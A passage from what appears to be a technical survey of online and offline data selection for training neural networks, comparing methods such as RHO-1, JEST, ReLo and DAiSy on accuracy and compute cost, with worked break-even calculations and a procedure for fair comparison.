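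Lin and colleagues trained the reference model on half a billion tokens of curated maths text, starting from the same base model as the learner. They then trained two learners on 15 billion tokens of web pages and measured average accuracy on nine maths and science tests:

| Base model | No further training | All tokens | RHO-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 13.4 | 21.6 | 38.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 52.0 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

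In a separate experiment on 80 billion tokens of general text, code and maths, RHO-1 beat ordinary training by an average of 6.8 points on 15 tests.

The ordinary runs never used the curated text, so the maths results combine the effect of selection with that of extra data. Lin and colleagues also tried training the reference model on the same web pages as the learner, without curated text. Average accuracy on six of the maths tests then rose by only 1.5 to 3.3 points, compared with about 23 points for TinyLlama with the curated reference model. This comparison doesn't isolate the value of the curated text, because the runs without it also scored tokens differently. They used the reference model's loss, the uncertainty of its predictions, or both, and ignored the learner's loss.

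### Later tests and alternatives

The learners in these experiments are small and old by 2026 standards, and later papers mostly use RHO-1 as a baseline. In the BLADE paper, for example, a regularly restarted reference model beat RHO-1's fixed one.

In *Token Utility Is Selection-Conditioned*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested RHO-1 on instruction tuning, which trains a model on prompts paired with responses. They fine-tuned three language models for maths, code and following instructions. With each model, their own method, BRIDGE, had a higher average score on the target tasks than RHO-1 and the other selection methods they tested.

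Unlike RHO-1, BRIDGE also deletes tokens from the prompt, so the choice of prompt tokens and the choice of response tokens depend on each other. For example, if a prompt states that x = 3 and y = 5, the model needs the first fact when it trains on the step "x² = 9" and the second when it trains on "2y = 10". BRIDGE scores each response token by how well its gradient agrees with the gradient on validation data, and uses the model's attention weights to pass that score to the prompt tokens that the response token relies on. It then alternates between choosing the best prompt tokens for the current response tokens and the best response tokens for the current prompt tokens.

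This is joint selection, as in JEST, but within a single example. Wu and colleagues compared it with choosing the two sides independently, using Llama-3.2-3B on MATH, a set of competition problems. Joint selection scored 0.34 points higher when BRIDGE kept 90% of the tokens on each side and 1.66 points higher when it kept 50%. BRIDGE is an offline method because it makes all its choices before the final training run.

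Another drawback of RHO-1 is that it needs a curated reference model, and *ssToken* (2025) calls for more practical and flexible approaches. *ESLM* (Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach, 2025) uses no reference model. It runs each candidate text through only the first few layers of the learner and keeps the texts with the highest average loss or uncertainty. It then runs the full model on those texts and trains on the tokens with the highest scores. In experiments with GPT-2 models of 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the method reached a given validation loss with less compute than ordinary training.

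High-loss selection has a poor record on mislabelled images, but Bal and colleagues use it with a different aim. When their program selects by loss, it minimises the average loss on the hardest tokens in each batch, which they connect to methods for making models robust to changes in the data. Selecting by uncertainty also avoids tokens that the learner confidently and correctly considers unlikely, such as misprints. It does not avoid "Bob" in the example above, since even a perfect model would be uncertain about which name comes next.

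### Scoring documents once with a proxy model

RHO-LOSS has to run the learner on every candidate, which takes a lot of compute when the learner is a large language model. Fan and Jaggi (2023), in *Irreducible Curriculum for Language Model Pretraining*, replaced the learner in the score with a smaller proxy model. They trained the proxy on separate data and saved its parameters early in training, $\theta'_{early}$, and at the end, $\theta'_{late}$. The score of a text $x$ is the amount by which the proxy's loss on it fell in between:

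$$s(x) = \ell(x;\theta'_{early}) - \ell(x;\theta'_{late})$$

The early proxy stands in for the learner and the late proxy for the reference model. Training starts with texts drawn at random from the top share $\lambda_0$ of the ranking. That share grows linearly until it covers the whole dataset at step $T_c$. With $\lambda_0 = 50\%$ and $T_c = 5{,}000$, the share is 75% at step 2,500.

This method is a curriculum rather than online selection, so the program cannot detect when the learner is ahead of or behind the schedule.

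Fan and Jaggi used a proxy with 82 million parameters and a learner with 124 million. Five of their six settings beat uniform sampling. The best lowered the average log-perplexity (the loss per token) from 3.810 with uniform sampling to 3.794, a 1.6% reduction in perplexity. The sixth started with the top 25% of texts and took the full 10,000 steps to include the rest, which may have been too slow for a learner that learns faster than its proxy. Presenting the lowest-scoring texts first was worse than uniform sampling in every setting, so the order does seem to matter slightly. Fan and Jaggi also report higher MMLU scores, but these range from 23% to 27% when guessing gives about 25%, and the reversed order did at least as well.

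In those runs, the program ranked texts separately within each of seven sources. When it ranked all the texts together, it mostly placed Wikipedia and general web pages at the top. Loss fell on those sources but rose on scientific papers, code and programming questions. A 0.5 drop in loss on code doesn't mean the same as a 0.5 drop on an encyclopedia article, because some kinds of text are much more predictable than others. A developer who applies reducible loss to a mixture of sources should therefore check how much of each source the program selects.

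### Scoring documents by their effect on the update

The loss measures how badly the learner does on a document, but not how training on it would change the learner. The gradient is a better guide to that change, although most optimisers alter it before they update the parameters. *OPUS* (2026) accounts for this alteration when selecting pretraining data. *OptiSelect* (Fan, Abdollahpoorrostam and Jaggi, 2026) extends the idea to five optimisers and compares them.

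Let $g_z$ be the gradient on candidate $z$, and $O_t(g_z)$ the direction that results when the optimiser transforms it. Let $g_V$ be the gradient on a held-out set from the target tasks. With learning rate $\eta$, the score of $z$ given the $n$ candidates already chosen is

$$U(z) = \eta\,O_t(g_z)\cdot g_V \;-\; \eta^2 n\,O_t(g_z)\cdot \bar{O}_t$$

where $\bar{O}_t$ is the average direction of the chosen candidates. The first term estimates how much a step on $z$ would lower the held-out loss. The second lowers the score of candidates that push the parameters in the same direction as those already in the batch.

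For AdamW, a common version of Adam, the transformation is Adam's division by $\sqrt{v_t}$. Suppose a model has two parameters, the held-out gradient is $(1, 1)$, and two candidates have the gradients $(4, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$. On raw gradients, the first candidate scores 4 and the second scores 1. If recent gradients have been large for the first parameter, so that $v_t = (100, 1)$, AdamW shrinks the first candidate's gradient to $(0.4, 0)$ and leaves the other unchanged. The second candidate then ranks higher, with a score of 1 against 0.4.

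Two learners with identical weights can therefore choose different data if their optimisers have seen different gradients. The selection rule has to include the optimiser's state:

$$\mathcal{T}_t = S(\theta_t,\,v_t,\,g_V,\,\mathcal{C}_t)$$

In Fan and colleagues' experiments, the program sampled candidates at random, giving those with higher scores higher probabilities. It updated $g_V$ every 1,000 steps, so its choices also depended on when the last update had happened.

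The table shows the loss on five question-answering and reasoning tasks after training with uniform sampling and after training with selection from twice as many candidates. Each pair of runs trained on the same number of tokens:

| Optimiser | How it treats the gradient | 124M, uniform | 124M, selected | 720M, uniform | 720M, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Divides by recent gradient size | 3.361 | 3.241 | 2.995 | 2.891 |
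| AdEMAMix | As AdamW, with a longer memory | 3.410 | 3.274 | 3.004 | 2.908 |
| Sophia | Divides by estimated curvature | 3.486 | 3.458 | 3.049 | 3.026 |
| Lion | Keeps only the sign | 3.417 | 3.399 | 3.018 | 3.022 |
| D-Muon | Equalises the directions in a matrix | 3.455 | 3.471 | 2.993 | 2.944 |

Selection helped most with AdamW and AdEMAMix. Fan and colleagues attribute this to the spread of the scores. If the scores are normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, selecting the best candidates improves the step by $c\,\sigma$ over a random choice, where $c$ depends only on the share of candidates kept. Lion mixes each gradient with a running average of earlier ones and keeps only the sign of the result. The average usually determines the sign, so most candidates lead to nearly the same step and get nearly the same score.

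The same formula gives a theoretical best size for the candidate batch. Keeping half of the candidates gives $c = 0.80$, keeping a quarter gives 1.27, and keeping a tenth gives 1.75. Dividing these gains by the number of candidates per selected text gives 0.40, 0.32 and 0.18. Under this model, a filtering ratio of 0.5 therefore gives the largest gain per candidate. The measured gains also peaked at 0.5.

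Scoring data with the optimiser used for training was not always best. When D-Muon trained the model, AdamW's transformation and even raw gradients selected better data than D-Muon's own transformation. A transformation that works well for updating a model evidently does not always work well for ranking data.

The gains in the table disappear when both methods process the same number of tokens. The program computes a full gradient for every candidate, so it processes twice as many tokens as it trains on. When Fan and colleagues let uniform sampling train on that many tokens, it reached lower loss and higher accuracy than selection with all five optimisers. The held-out set also came from the five tasks used to measure the loss, which gave the selection runs information that uniform sampling lacked. Each result comes from a single run, so small differences such as those for Lion may be due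 to chance.

### RHO-LOSS in fine-tuning comparisons

Fine-tuning papers usually apply RHO-LOSS to whole examples. *Bandit Guided Submodular Curriculum for Adaptive Subset Selection* compared it with several other rules for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B on instructions, keeping 8 of every 16 examples:

| Selection rule | Average score | TyDiQA |
|---|---|---|
| High loss | 45.2 | 55.4 |
| Similarity to validation examples | 45.8 | 54.2 |
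| Gradient length | 46.4 | 54.6 |
| RHO-LOSS | 46.4 | 55.2 |
| GREATS | 47.8 | 55.7 |
| OnlineSubmod | 49.6 | 55.9 |

OnlineSubmod, the paper's own method, has several rules for choosing a representative or varied batch. In most steps, it uses the rule whose batch is predicted to lower the validation loss most. On TyDiQA, a multilingual question-answering test, all the methods score within 1.7 points of each other.

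The table has no result for uniform sampling, so it doesn't show whether RHO-LOSS helped. In Chen and colleagues' tests of LOOM on Llama-3.1-8B, RHO-LOSS did better than training on a random half of the candidates but slightly worse than training on all of them.

The OnlineSubmod comparison also used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a general assistant, as the reference model, whereas the derivation of RHO-LOSS uses a model trained on data from the target task. OnlineSubmod and GREATS, by contrast, used validation examples directly. The two Llama generations also split text into tokens differently, so subtracting their average losses per token would compare quantities in different units. The result is therefore better evidence about using an off-the-shelf model as the reference than about reducible loss in general.

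### Reducible loss as a replay priority

Sujit, Nath and colleagues (2022) proposed ReLo in *Prioritizing Samples in Reinforcement Learning with Reducible Loss* to address the weakness of prioritised experience replay when rewards are noisy. An agent that learns by acting has no obvious holdout set, because its experiences change as it learns. Many such agents already keep an older copy of their own network, the target network, to make training more stable, and ReLo uses this copy as the reference model.

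Both networks estimate the future reward from a situation and an action. The loss is the squared gap between that estimate and a revised one, which adds the reward the agent received to the target network's estimate for the next situation. The priority is the difference between the two losses, with negative values set to zero and a small constant $\epsilon$ added:

$$p_i = \max\bigl(\ell_i(\theta_t)-\ell_i(\bar\theta),\,0\bigr)+\epsilon$$

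$\bar\theta$ stands for the parameters of the target network, an older copy of the current network. Suppose the revised estimate is 10. If the reward was due to chance and both networks predict 5, both losses are 25 and the priority is close to zero. If the current network predicts 6 and the target network predicts 9, the losses are 16 and 1, and the priority is about 15.

The second case shows how much ReLo differs from RHO-LOSS. A high priority means that the current network fits a transition worse than an older copy of itself, for instance because it has forgotten something. The older copy has no additional data, so the score can't measure what the agent could learn from elsewhere. New transitions have to enter the memory at the maximum priority, because otherwise the agent might never train on them. ReLo then draws transitions at random and weights them to correct for the uneven sampling,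 as ordinary prioritised replay does.

Sujit and colleagues illustrated the difference in a 7-by-7 grid. The agent gets a reward of 2 in the far corner and a random reward between −0.5 and 0.5 on a square near the centre. Ordinary prioritised replay kept replaying experience from the random-reward square and, with limited experience, failed to learn the way to the corner. ReLo and uniform replay did not have this problem.

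ReLo also did better than prioritised replay overall on four sets of control tasks and games. It beat both uniform and prioritised replay on six of nine simulated robot tasks. The Atari test covered 24 games but only 2 million frames of each, a hundredth of the usual length, so it provides little evidence about fully trained agents. ReLo adds little computation because it needs only one more forward pass through a network the program already has.

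### Selecting prompts by pass rate

Reinforcement learning for language models often uses tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems. The model writes several answers to each prompt, and the program gives correct answers a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0. The update makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. A selection method can choose prompts by their pass rate $p$, the probability that the model's next answer is correct.

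The average reward is $p$, so a correct answer is $1-p$ above it and a wrong answer is $p$ below it. The mean squared difference from the average measures how much the rewards distinguish between answers:

$$p\,(1-p)^2+(1-p)\,p^2 = p(1-p)$$

This score is highest at $p = 0.5$ and zero at 0 and 1. The last column shows how often eight answers to the same prompt would all get the same reward, which leaves nothing to learn from the comparison:

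| Pass rate | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Score $p(1-p)$ | All eight the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | +0.9 | −0.1 | 0.09 | 43% |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.8% |
| 0.9 | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0.09 | 43% |

Each rare outcome has a large effect, whether it is a success at a pass rate of 0.1 or a failure at 0.9.

The program must estimate the true pass rate from the model's answers, and generating these takes much more compute than calculating a loss. Eight answers give only a rough estimate. If a prompt's true pass rate is 0.1, there is a 43% chance that all eight answers are wrong. A program that drops every prompt with no correct answer would then discard a problem the model can sometimes solve. Reusing answers from earlier steps saves compute, but the pass rate may have changed since.

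Whether $p(1-p)$ is the right score also depends on the training algorithm. GRPO, a widely used method, divides each reward's difference from the group average by the group's standard deviation, $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. At a pass rate of 0.1, a correct answer gets +3 and a wrong one −0.33. The mean square of these values is 1 at every pass rate between 0 and 1, so by this measure a prompt at 0.1 provides as strong a signal as one at 0.5, if the group contains both correct and wrong answers. Filtering out prompts whose answers all get the same reward is still useful, but there is less reason to prefer prompts at 0.5.

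If the dataset gives the wrong solution to a problem, the model's pass rate is usually close to zero, so pass-rate selection skips the problem. But a yes-or-no question that the model answers by guessing has a pass rate of 0.5, which earns the highest possible score, and the question may keep that score throughout training. A developer can find such prompts by checking whether their pass rates rise after the model has trained on them.

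Pass rates change as the model learns, so selecting by them makes the choice of prompts depend on the model's state, as in RHO-LOSS. In reinforcement learning, the model also writes the answers it trains on, which adds a second dependence. If $\mathcal{A}_t$ stands for the answers to the candidate prompts and $\pi_{\theta_t}$ for the model's probabilities of writing them, then

$$\mathcal{A}_t \sim \pi_{\theta_t}(\,\cdot\mid\mathcal{C}_t), \qquad \mathcal{T}_t = S(\theta_t,\,\mathcal{C}_t,\,\mathcal{A}_t)$$

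Drawing the prompts uniformly removes only the dependence through $S$. Two runs with the same prompts in the same order can still train on different text, because a small difference in parameters can change a word in an answer and everything that follows it. The selection rule is also limited to what the model has generated. If none of the answers generated at a step uses a certain method, no choice of prompts or answers from that step can reward that method.

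## Working out whether selection saves compute

All of these methods use computation for scoring in order to use less for training. Papers report the result as fewer updates, less total computation or less elapsed time, and a run can improve on one of these measures but do worse on another. A run that needs half as many updates may use twice as much total computation, yet still finish sooner if extra machines do the scoring.

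### The break-even point

A backward pass takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass on one example costs 1 unit, a full training pass costs 3. Let $k = B/b$ be the number of candidates per selected example, and $c$ the cost of scoring one candidate. The cost of an update, relative to uniform sampling, is then

$$\alpha = \frac{3 + kc}{3}$$

If selection reaches the same performance with $r$ times fewer updates, it uses $r/\alpha$ times less compute, so it saves compute only when $r > \alpha$.

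With stored reference losses, RHO-LOSS needs one forward pass of the learner per candidate, so $c = 1$. If it keeps one candidate in ten, it spends 10 units on scoring and 3 on training for every selected example. That makes 13 units instead of 3, so it has to cut the updates by a factor of more than 4.3. A program that reuses the learner's forward passes on the selected examples saves 1 unit:

| Filtering ratio | Candidates per selected example | Break-even, separate passes | Break-even, reused passes |
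|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 2.67 | 2.33 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 4.33 | 4.00 |

Reuse isn't always possible. With batch normalisation, for example, the forward pass for scoring and the one for training may use different statistics.

On Clothing-1M, RHO-LOSS cut the updates needed for 69% accuracy by a factor of 15, which is 3.5 times less computation by the formula. Mindermann and colleagues report a factor of 2.7, which also includes training the reference model. The saving depends on the target accuracy. RHO-LOSS reached 60% in 1 epoch and uniform sampling in 2, but RHO-LOSS used about twice as much computation to get there.

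RHO-LOSS also falls short of break-even on the small image datasets. Wherever uniform sampling reached the target accuracy, it cut the number of updates by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6. On the full CIFAR-10 training set the factor was 3.8, still below the 4.3 needed to break even. On CoLA, a test of whether sentences are grammatical, the factor was 11 at one target. Mindermann and colleagues designed their implementation to save time, not computation, so most of their results are best read as savings in updates.

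### JEST and Flexi-JEST

At a filtering ratio of 0.8, JEST scores five candidates for each one it keeps. The learner's forward passes take 5 units of compute, and training on the selected example takes 2 more because the program reuses its forward pass. If the reference model also has to process all five candidates, the total is 12 units, or 4 times the compute of uniform sampling. With stored reference embeddings, the total is 7 units, or 2.33 times.

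Evans and colleagues reduced this further with Flexi-JEST, which scores images at low resolution. An image encoder of this kind cuts a picture into square patches and processes them together. Patches of 32 by 32 pixels instead of 16 by 16 mean a quarter as many patches, and the forward pass costs about $A = 0.28$ units. The learner also has to train at this resolution, or its scores would be poor, so half of each training batch uses large patches. The cost per selected example is

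$$3\left(\tfrac{1}{2}+\tfrac{1}{2}A\right) + 5A = 1.92 + 1.40 = 3.32$$

This is about 1.1 times the cost of uniform sampling, and Evans and colleagues use 1.10.

Part of this reduction comes from the lower resolution rather than from selection. Uniform sampling could also train on half of its images at low resolution, which would take 1.92 units per example. Against that baseline, Flexi-JEST uses 1.7 times as much compute per update. Evans and colleagues ran such a comparison at a filtering ratio of 0.5, and Flexi-JEST performed better as long as at least a quarter of the selected data used the low resolution. However, they equalised only the compute used to train the learner, not the compute used for scoring.

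The paper's headline figures, up to 13 times fewer iterations and 10 times less computation, come from different models. Full-resolution JEST needed 13 times fewer updates than SigLIP's run on 40 billion examples, but each update took 2.33 times as much computation, so it used 5.6 times less computation overall. Flexi-JEST needed 11 times fewer updates, each taking 1.10 times as much computation, which gives the factor of 10.

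### Adding the reference model's costs

Evans and colleagues report that complete runs on 4 billion examples use 23% of SigLIP's total computation with JEST and 11% with Flexi-JEST. Both methods train on a tenth as many examples as SigLIP. JEST's learner uses 2.33 times as much computation per example, which gives 23%, and Flexi-JEST's uses 1.10 times as much, which gives 11%. Neither figure includes the computation for training the reference model or running it on the candidates.

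The missing amounts of compute can be estimated from other figures in the paper. Training the reference model on 5 billion examples took 15 billion units if it is as large as the learner. The learner's 4 billion examples were selected from 20 billion candidates, and running the reference model separately on each candidate takes 20 billion units. This falls to 1 billion if the dataset contains about a billion distinct pairs and the program stores their embeddings.

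| Cost in billions of units | SigLIP | JEST | Flexi-JEST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the learner, including its own scoring | 120 | 28 | 13 |
| Training the reference model | – | 15 | 15 |
| Running the reference model on the candidates | – | 1 to 20 | 1 to 20 |
| Total | 120 | 44 to 63 | 29 to 48 |
| Share of SigLIP's total | 100% | 37% to 53% | 24% to 40% |

JEST still uses only about a third to a half of SigLIP's computation and gets better average results. This estimate leaves out the computation needed to filter the curated data and generate the captions, which the paper doesn't report. It also leaves out storage for the reference embeddings, which take up about 3 terabytes for a billion pairs at two bytes per number.

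The saving is less certain in short runs. In the main JEST experiment, the uniform run on 3 billion examples used 9 billion units of computation. JEST matched it with 7 billion at a filtering ratio of 0.8 and about 8 billion at 0.5 and 0.9, so the strictest ratio, 0.9, needed the fewest updates but not the least computation. Training a reference model on 1 billion examples adds 3 billion units, and storing its embeddings for a billion pairs adds another 1 billion. A single JEST run would therefore use 11 billion units, more than uniform sampling. If several runs share the reference model and embeddings, each saves 2 billion units against the 4 billion they share, so JEST's total equals that of uniform sampling after two runs and is lower from the third.

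### Small scoring models

Scoring in RHO-LOSS still takes substantial compute with a small reference model, because the learner has to process every candidate. *Bad Students Make Great Teachers* (Evans, Pathak and colleagues, 2023) replaces the learner in the score with a small "online" model that is the same size as the reference model and trains on the same batches as the learner. The score is the online model's loss minus the reference model's.

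Let $s$ be the cost of a forward pass through one of the small models, in units of the learner's, and $\beta$ the share of updates that the learner still needs. The program keeps half of the candidates, so it runs two small models on two candidates for every selected example. If the reference model trains on as many examples as the uniform baseline, the total cost per baseline update is

$$\beta\,(\underbrace{3}_{\text{learner}} + \underbrace{4s}_{\text{scoring}} + \underbrace{3s}_{\text{online model}}) + \underbrace{3s}_{\text{reference model}}$$

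and the method saves computation if this is less than 3.

The learner in the classification experiments was ViT-L, a large image model, trained on JFT-300M, a collection of 300 million photos in which about 20% of the labels are wrong. Scoring models that used 1/47 of the learner's compute reduced the number of updates by 26%. The formula then gives $0.74 \times 3.15 + 0.06 = 2.39$, or 20% less computation than uniform sampling. Scoring models that used a quarter of the learner's compute reduced updates by 31%, but raised the total to 4.03, or 34% more computation than uniform sampling. Scoring models that used about 1/1,000 of the learner's compute still reduced updates by 16%.

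The same trade-off appears with ActiveCLIP, the version for image-text models. The table shows the savings at the point where each run matched uniform sampling on ImageNet:

| Scoring models | Fewer updates | Change in total computation |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 43% | −26% |
| Same size as the learner | 51% | +163% |

The abstract gives savings of up to 51% in updates and 25% in computation. As with JEST, no single run achieved both.

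The published figures also don't all count the same computation. The ActiveCLIP results match the formula above, which includes training the online model. The result for a smaller classifier, ViT-B, matches only if that training is left out. The paper reports 18% fewer updates and 3% less computation for ViT-B, but if the online model's training is included, computation increases by about 3.5%. For much larger learners, such as ViT-L, the omission hardly matters.

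In the same experiment, RHO-LOSS with a tiny reference model saved no updates and used 79% more computation. Pairing the tiny reference model with a small online model worked better than pairing it with the learner itself, probably because a large learner soon overtakes a tiny reference model, while two small models of equal size stay comparable.

### Elapsed time

Extra machines can reduce elapsed time even when selection increases total computation. Each forward pass is independent, at least for models that score examples one by one, so any number of machines can share the scoring. With ten candidates per selected example, scoring takes 10 units of computation for every 3 units of training, so about 3.3 scoring machines per training machine are enough to keep up with training. Elapsed time then falls by the full factor $r$, apart from the time to send new parameters to the scoring machines.

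Evans and colleagues built a system for ActiveCLIP in which a separate server scored candidates while the learner trained. The learner ran as fast as with uniform sampling, even when the scoring models were as large as the learner itself. With scoring models of that size, the learner needs about half the time, but the whole run uses 2.6 times the computation. If no reference model exists yet, training one adds to the total time.

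Uniform sampling could also use the additional machines to train on larger batches. Mindermann and colleagues argue that larger batches soon stop reducing training time, whereas scoring can still be spread over more machines. They also point out that forward passes work with low-precision arithmetic, which can make them about 10 times faster than a full training pass instead of 3 times. Measured in time, $c$ is then 0.3, and the break-even factor for keeping one candidate in ten drops from 4.3 to 2.

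Both methods should run on the same machines when their elapsed times are compared. Counting operations alone can also mislead, because it ignores the time spent reading memory and communicating. Measured time varies between runs even on one machine.

### An independent test on BERT

Kaddour and colleagues avoided some of these problems by measuring every run in the time it would take on a fixed reference machine. They timed a training step of each method on that machine and multiplied by the number of steps. They trained a 120-million-parameter version of BERT for the equivalent of 6, 12 or 24 hours on one RTX 3090 graphics card. Each method's learning rate decayed fully by the end of its budget. They trained on C4, a collection of web pages, and did further 12-hour runs on books and Wikipedia or on MiniPile, a mixture that also includes code and mathematics.

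They tuned the size of RHO-LOSS's candidate batch and found that larger batches gave worse results, so they trained on half of the candidates. By the formula, each update then takes 1.67 times as much compute as with uniform sampling, so RHO-LOSS gets three updates for every five that uniform sampling gets with the same compute. They didn't count the compute used to train the reference model or run it on the data.

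In a separate 12-hour test, they also made scoring free. RHO-LOSS then had as many updates as uniform sampling and kept one candidate in ten. Without this allowance, the run would have taken 5.3 times as long, which is more than the factor of 4.3 that the operation count predicts. The table shows average scores on GLUE and SuperGLUE, two sets of language-understanding tests, after training on C4:

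| Budget | GLUE, uniform | GLUE, RHO-LOSS | SuperGLUE, uniform | SuperGLUE, RHO-LOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 hours | 77.1 | 75.7 | 57.8 | 57.6 |
| 12 hours | 77.8 | 76.5 | 58.5 | 57.8 |
| 24 hours | 78.3 | 77.8 | 58.6 | 58.7 |
| 12 hours, free scoring | 77.8 | 77.2 | – | – |

With scoring included, RHO-LOSS did not improve validation loss on any of the three datasets. After 24 hours on C4, its loss was 2.16, against 2.10 for uniform sampling. When scoring was not counted, its loss was slightly lower than that of uniform sampling (2.19 against 2.21), but it still did worse on GLUE. The selected text was therefore hardly better to train on than random text in this setting, so the compute spent on scoring is not the only reason for the result.

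The test is strong evidence against RHO-LOSS for short pretraining runs on ordinary text. It covers one small language model and budgets of up to a day, so it provides little evidence about image-text models or reference models trained on curated data. The gap on GLUE also shrank from 1.4 points after 6 hours to 0.5 after 24, a difference within the variation between runs.

### Predicting the score: DAiSy

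Fan and Jaggi (2026), in *DAiSy*, made scoring cheaper by predicting the scores, so that no language model has to process the candidates during the run. Before the run, a separate language model turns every document $x$ into an embedding $\phi(x)$ of 768 numbers. A candidate's score is a weighted sum of these numbers:

$$s_t(x) = w_t\cdot\phi(x)$$

The program learns the weights from documents the learner trains on anyway. During the backward pass, it measures how closely each document's gradient aligns with the gradient on a set of target texts. It ranks the documents in the batch by this alignment and converts the ranks into values $r(x)$ that follow a bell curve, so that a few extreme raw values don't dominate. It then uses regression to find the weights that best predict $r(x)$ from $\phi(x)$, counting older batches less. The weights adapt as the learner changes, but the predictions lose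 some accuracy because a linear rule can use only the information in the fixed embeddings.

Measuring the agreement adds 5.0% to the operations for training, and updating the target gradient every 200 steps adds 0.6%. Fan and Jaggi compared the method with uniform sampling and two other online methods on a model with 124 million parameters. OPUS computes gradients for the candidates, and MATES trains a BERT model to predict their usefulness. The table shows the GPU-hours (one graphics processor running for an hour) needed to train on 33.6 billion tokens:

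| Method | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Uniform sampling | 28.8 |
| DAiSy, 2 to 64 candidates per selected example | 32.6 to 43.4 |
| MATES | 76.8 |
| OPUS (estimate for a full run) | 209 |

DAiSy's measured overhead is 13% to 51%, far more than its 5.6% overhead in operations. MATES and OPUS both had a higher loss on the target tasks than uniform sampling when they had used as many GPU-hours as the complete uniform run.

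With four candidates per selected example, DAiSy reached uniform sampling's final loss on those tasks with 7.6 times fewer tokens. Even at the highest measured overhead, that would cut GPU-hours fivefold. With a 720-million-parameter model, DAiSy needed 4.7 times fewer tokens.

The 5.6% excludes the embeddings. The embedding model, XLM-RoBERTa-base, is about as large as the 124-million-parameter learner, excluding vocabulary tables, so embedding a full document should take roughly 1 unit. With four candidates per selected document, embedding adds 4 units to the 3 for training, which would reduce the saving from at least fivefold to about threefold. With 64 candidates, embedding would take about 20 times as much computation as training. DAiSy therefore makes most sense when many runs share the embeddings or when the learner is much larger than the embedding model.

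The gains also depend on the target texts. For the 7.6-fold saving, the target was training questions from the same five benchmarks used to measure the loss, and uniform sampling had no access to those questions. When the target was a sample of ordinary web pages spread across topics, DAiSy did no better than uniform sampling. When it was educational web text, average accuracy on eight tests rose from 43.2% to as much as 46.5%, but the loss on general web text worsened from 2.89 to 3.17. A fixed rule that picks documents with embeddings similar to the benchmark questions did about as well as DAiSy with four candidates per selected document (45.1% and 45.2%). DAiSy did better than the rule only with stricter selection, and its lead reached 2.1 points with 64 candidates.

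### Why the results differ

Selection has more to gain when many examples are useless. Clothing-1M has unreliable labels and the learner passes through it several times, so selection can skip both mislabeled pictures and those the learner has already learned. The BERT runs made less than one pass over C4, where few passages are wholly useless, even if they contain some unpredictable words. Noisy data alone don't guarantee a saving, though. On JFT-300M, whose labels are also unreliable, selecting by reducible loss saved about a third of the updates when the reference model was as large as the learner, but RHO-LOSS saved none with a tiny reference model.

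The learning-rate schedule can also create an apparent speedup. A model usually reaches its best performance only after the learning rate has decayed. Suppose a uniform run has a schedule of 100,000 steps and a selective run has one of 50,000. Comparing them at step 50,000 is unfair because only the selective run has finished its schedule. A uniform run planned for 50,000 steps might have done just as well. Kaddour and colleagues found this flaw in several papers on efficient training, though they do not list RHO-LOSS among them. Mindermann and colleagues used PyTorch's default settings, which keep the learning rate constant. A constant rate may have held back uniform sampling more than RHO-LOSS, because uniform batches contain more wrong labels.

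The main JEST experiment has the opposite bias. JEST matched the finished uniform run a third of the way through its own schedule, so a shorter schedule might have shown a larger saving. In the comparison with SigLIP, the speedup factor is inflated because uniform sampling gains little from more data. It reached 73.6% on ImageNet after 4 billion examples and 76.7% after 40 billion, so any method that adds about 3 points at 4 billion examples looks ten times faster.

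Much of the remaining disagreement is about how to count compute that several runs can share. Mindermann and colleagues used one reference model for 40 runs, so it added negligible compute to each. A laboratory that trains one large model on new data has to count all of the reference model's compute toward that single run. A reference model that restarts from the learner, as in BLADE, can't be shared between runs.

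### A fair test

A developer can find out whether selection saves computation by comparing finished runs with the same budget:

1. Choose the budget in GPU-hours on one kind of machine, and choose the tests, before training anything.
2. Subtract the cost of the reference model, its scores and any embeddings from the selective run's budget. If other runs really will use them, divide the cost by the number of runs and report the undivided figure too.
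3. Time a few hundred steps of each method, work out how many updates fit into the budget, and set each learning rate to finish decaying at the last one.
4. Let uniform sampling train on the holdout or curated data as well, and give it any other improvement, such as low-resolution images, that the selective run uses.
5. Spend the same effort on tuning both methods, and repeat the runs with several random seeds and at least two budgets.
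6. Compare only the final models, on general data as well as on the target tasks.

For example, suppose the budget is 100 GPU-hours, enough for a million uniform updates. The reference model takes 10 of those hours, and each selective update takes 2.33 times as much compute as a uniform one. The selective run then has time for about 386,000 updates, and it saves compute if its final model is better than the uniform run's model after a million updates.

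If the selection run loses to the uniform run when scoring counts toward the compute budget, a further selection run that leaves scoring out of the budget can show why. This run gets a million updates, like the uniform one. If it wins, the selected data are better, and a scoring model that uses less compute or additional machines may make the method worthwhile. If it also loses, the selection rule itself needs to change.

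## How the model and its selected data influence each other

In online selection, every update to the learner changes the scores used to choose the next batches. This feedback can steer training towards whatever the learner does worst at, but it can also keep a group of examples out of training for an entire run.

### Stabilising feedback

Training on an example usually lowers its loss and score, so the example drops out of the training batch. Mindermann and colleagues point out that RHO-LOSS selects it again in the next epoch if the learner has forgotten it. Engineers call this negative feedback because a change in the loss triggers a response that reverses it.

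The same process evens out reducible loss across groups of examples. Suppose jackets have a reducible loss of 1.8 and coats 0.9. The program trains mostly on jackets until their reducible loss has fallen to 0.9, then trains on both, and the two reducible losses fall together. The learner's total loss can still differ between the groups. If the reference model's loss is 0.5 higher on coats than on jackets, the learner's loss on coats will also stay about 0.5 higher once the reducible losses are equal.

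Mindermann and colleagues measured this effect by counting how many of the selected images the learner already classified correctly. RHO-LOSS, high-loss selection and selection by gradient length all picked fewer of these images than uniform sampling. The count is a rough measure of wasted training, since a learner can still improve on images it classifies correctly but with low confidence.

The correction works only if the program rescores examples it has skipped. Loshchilov and Hutter's method weakens the correction because it uses out-of-date losses. In a run of less than one epoch, the learner can relearn what it forgets only from similar examples.

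### Self-reinforcing feedback

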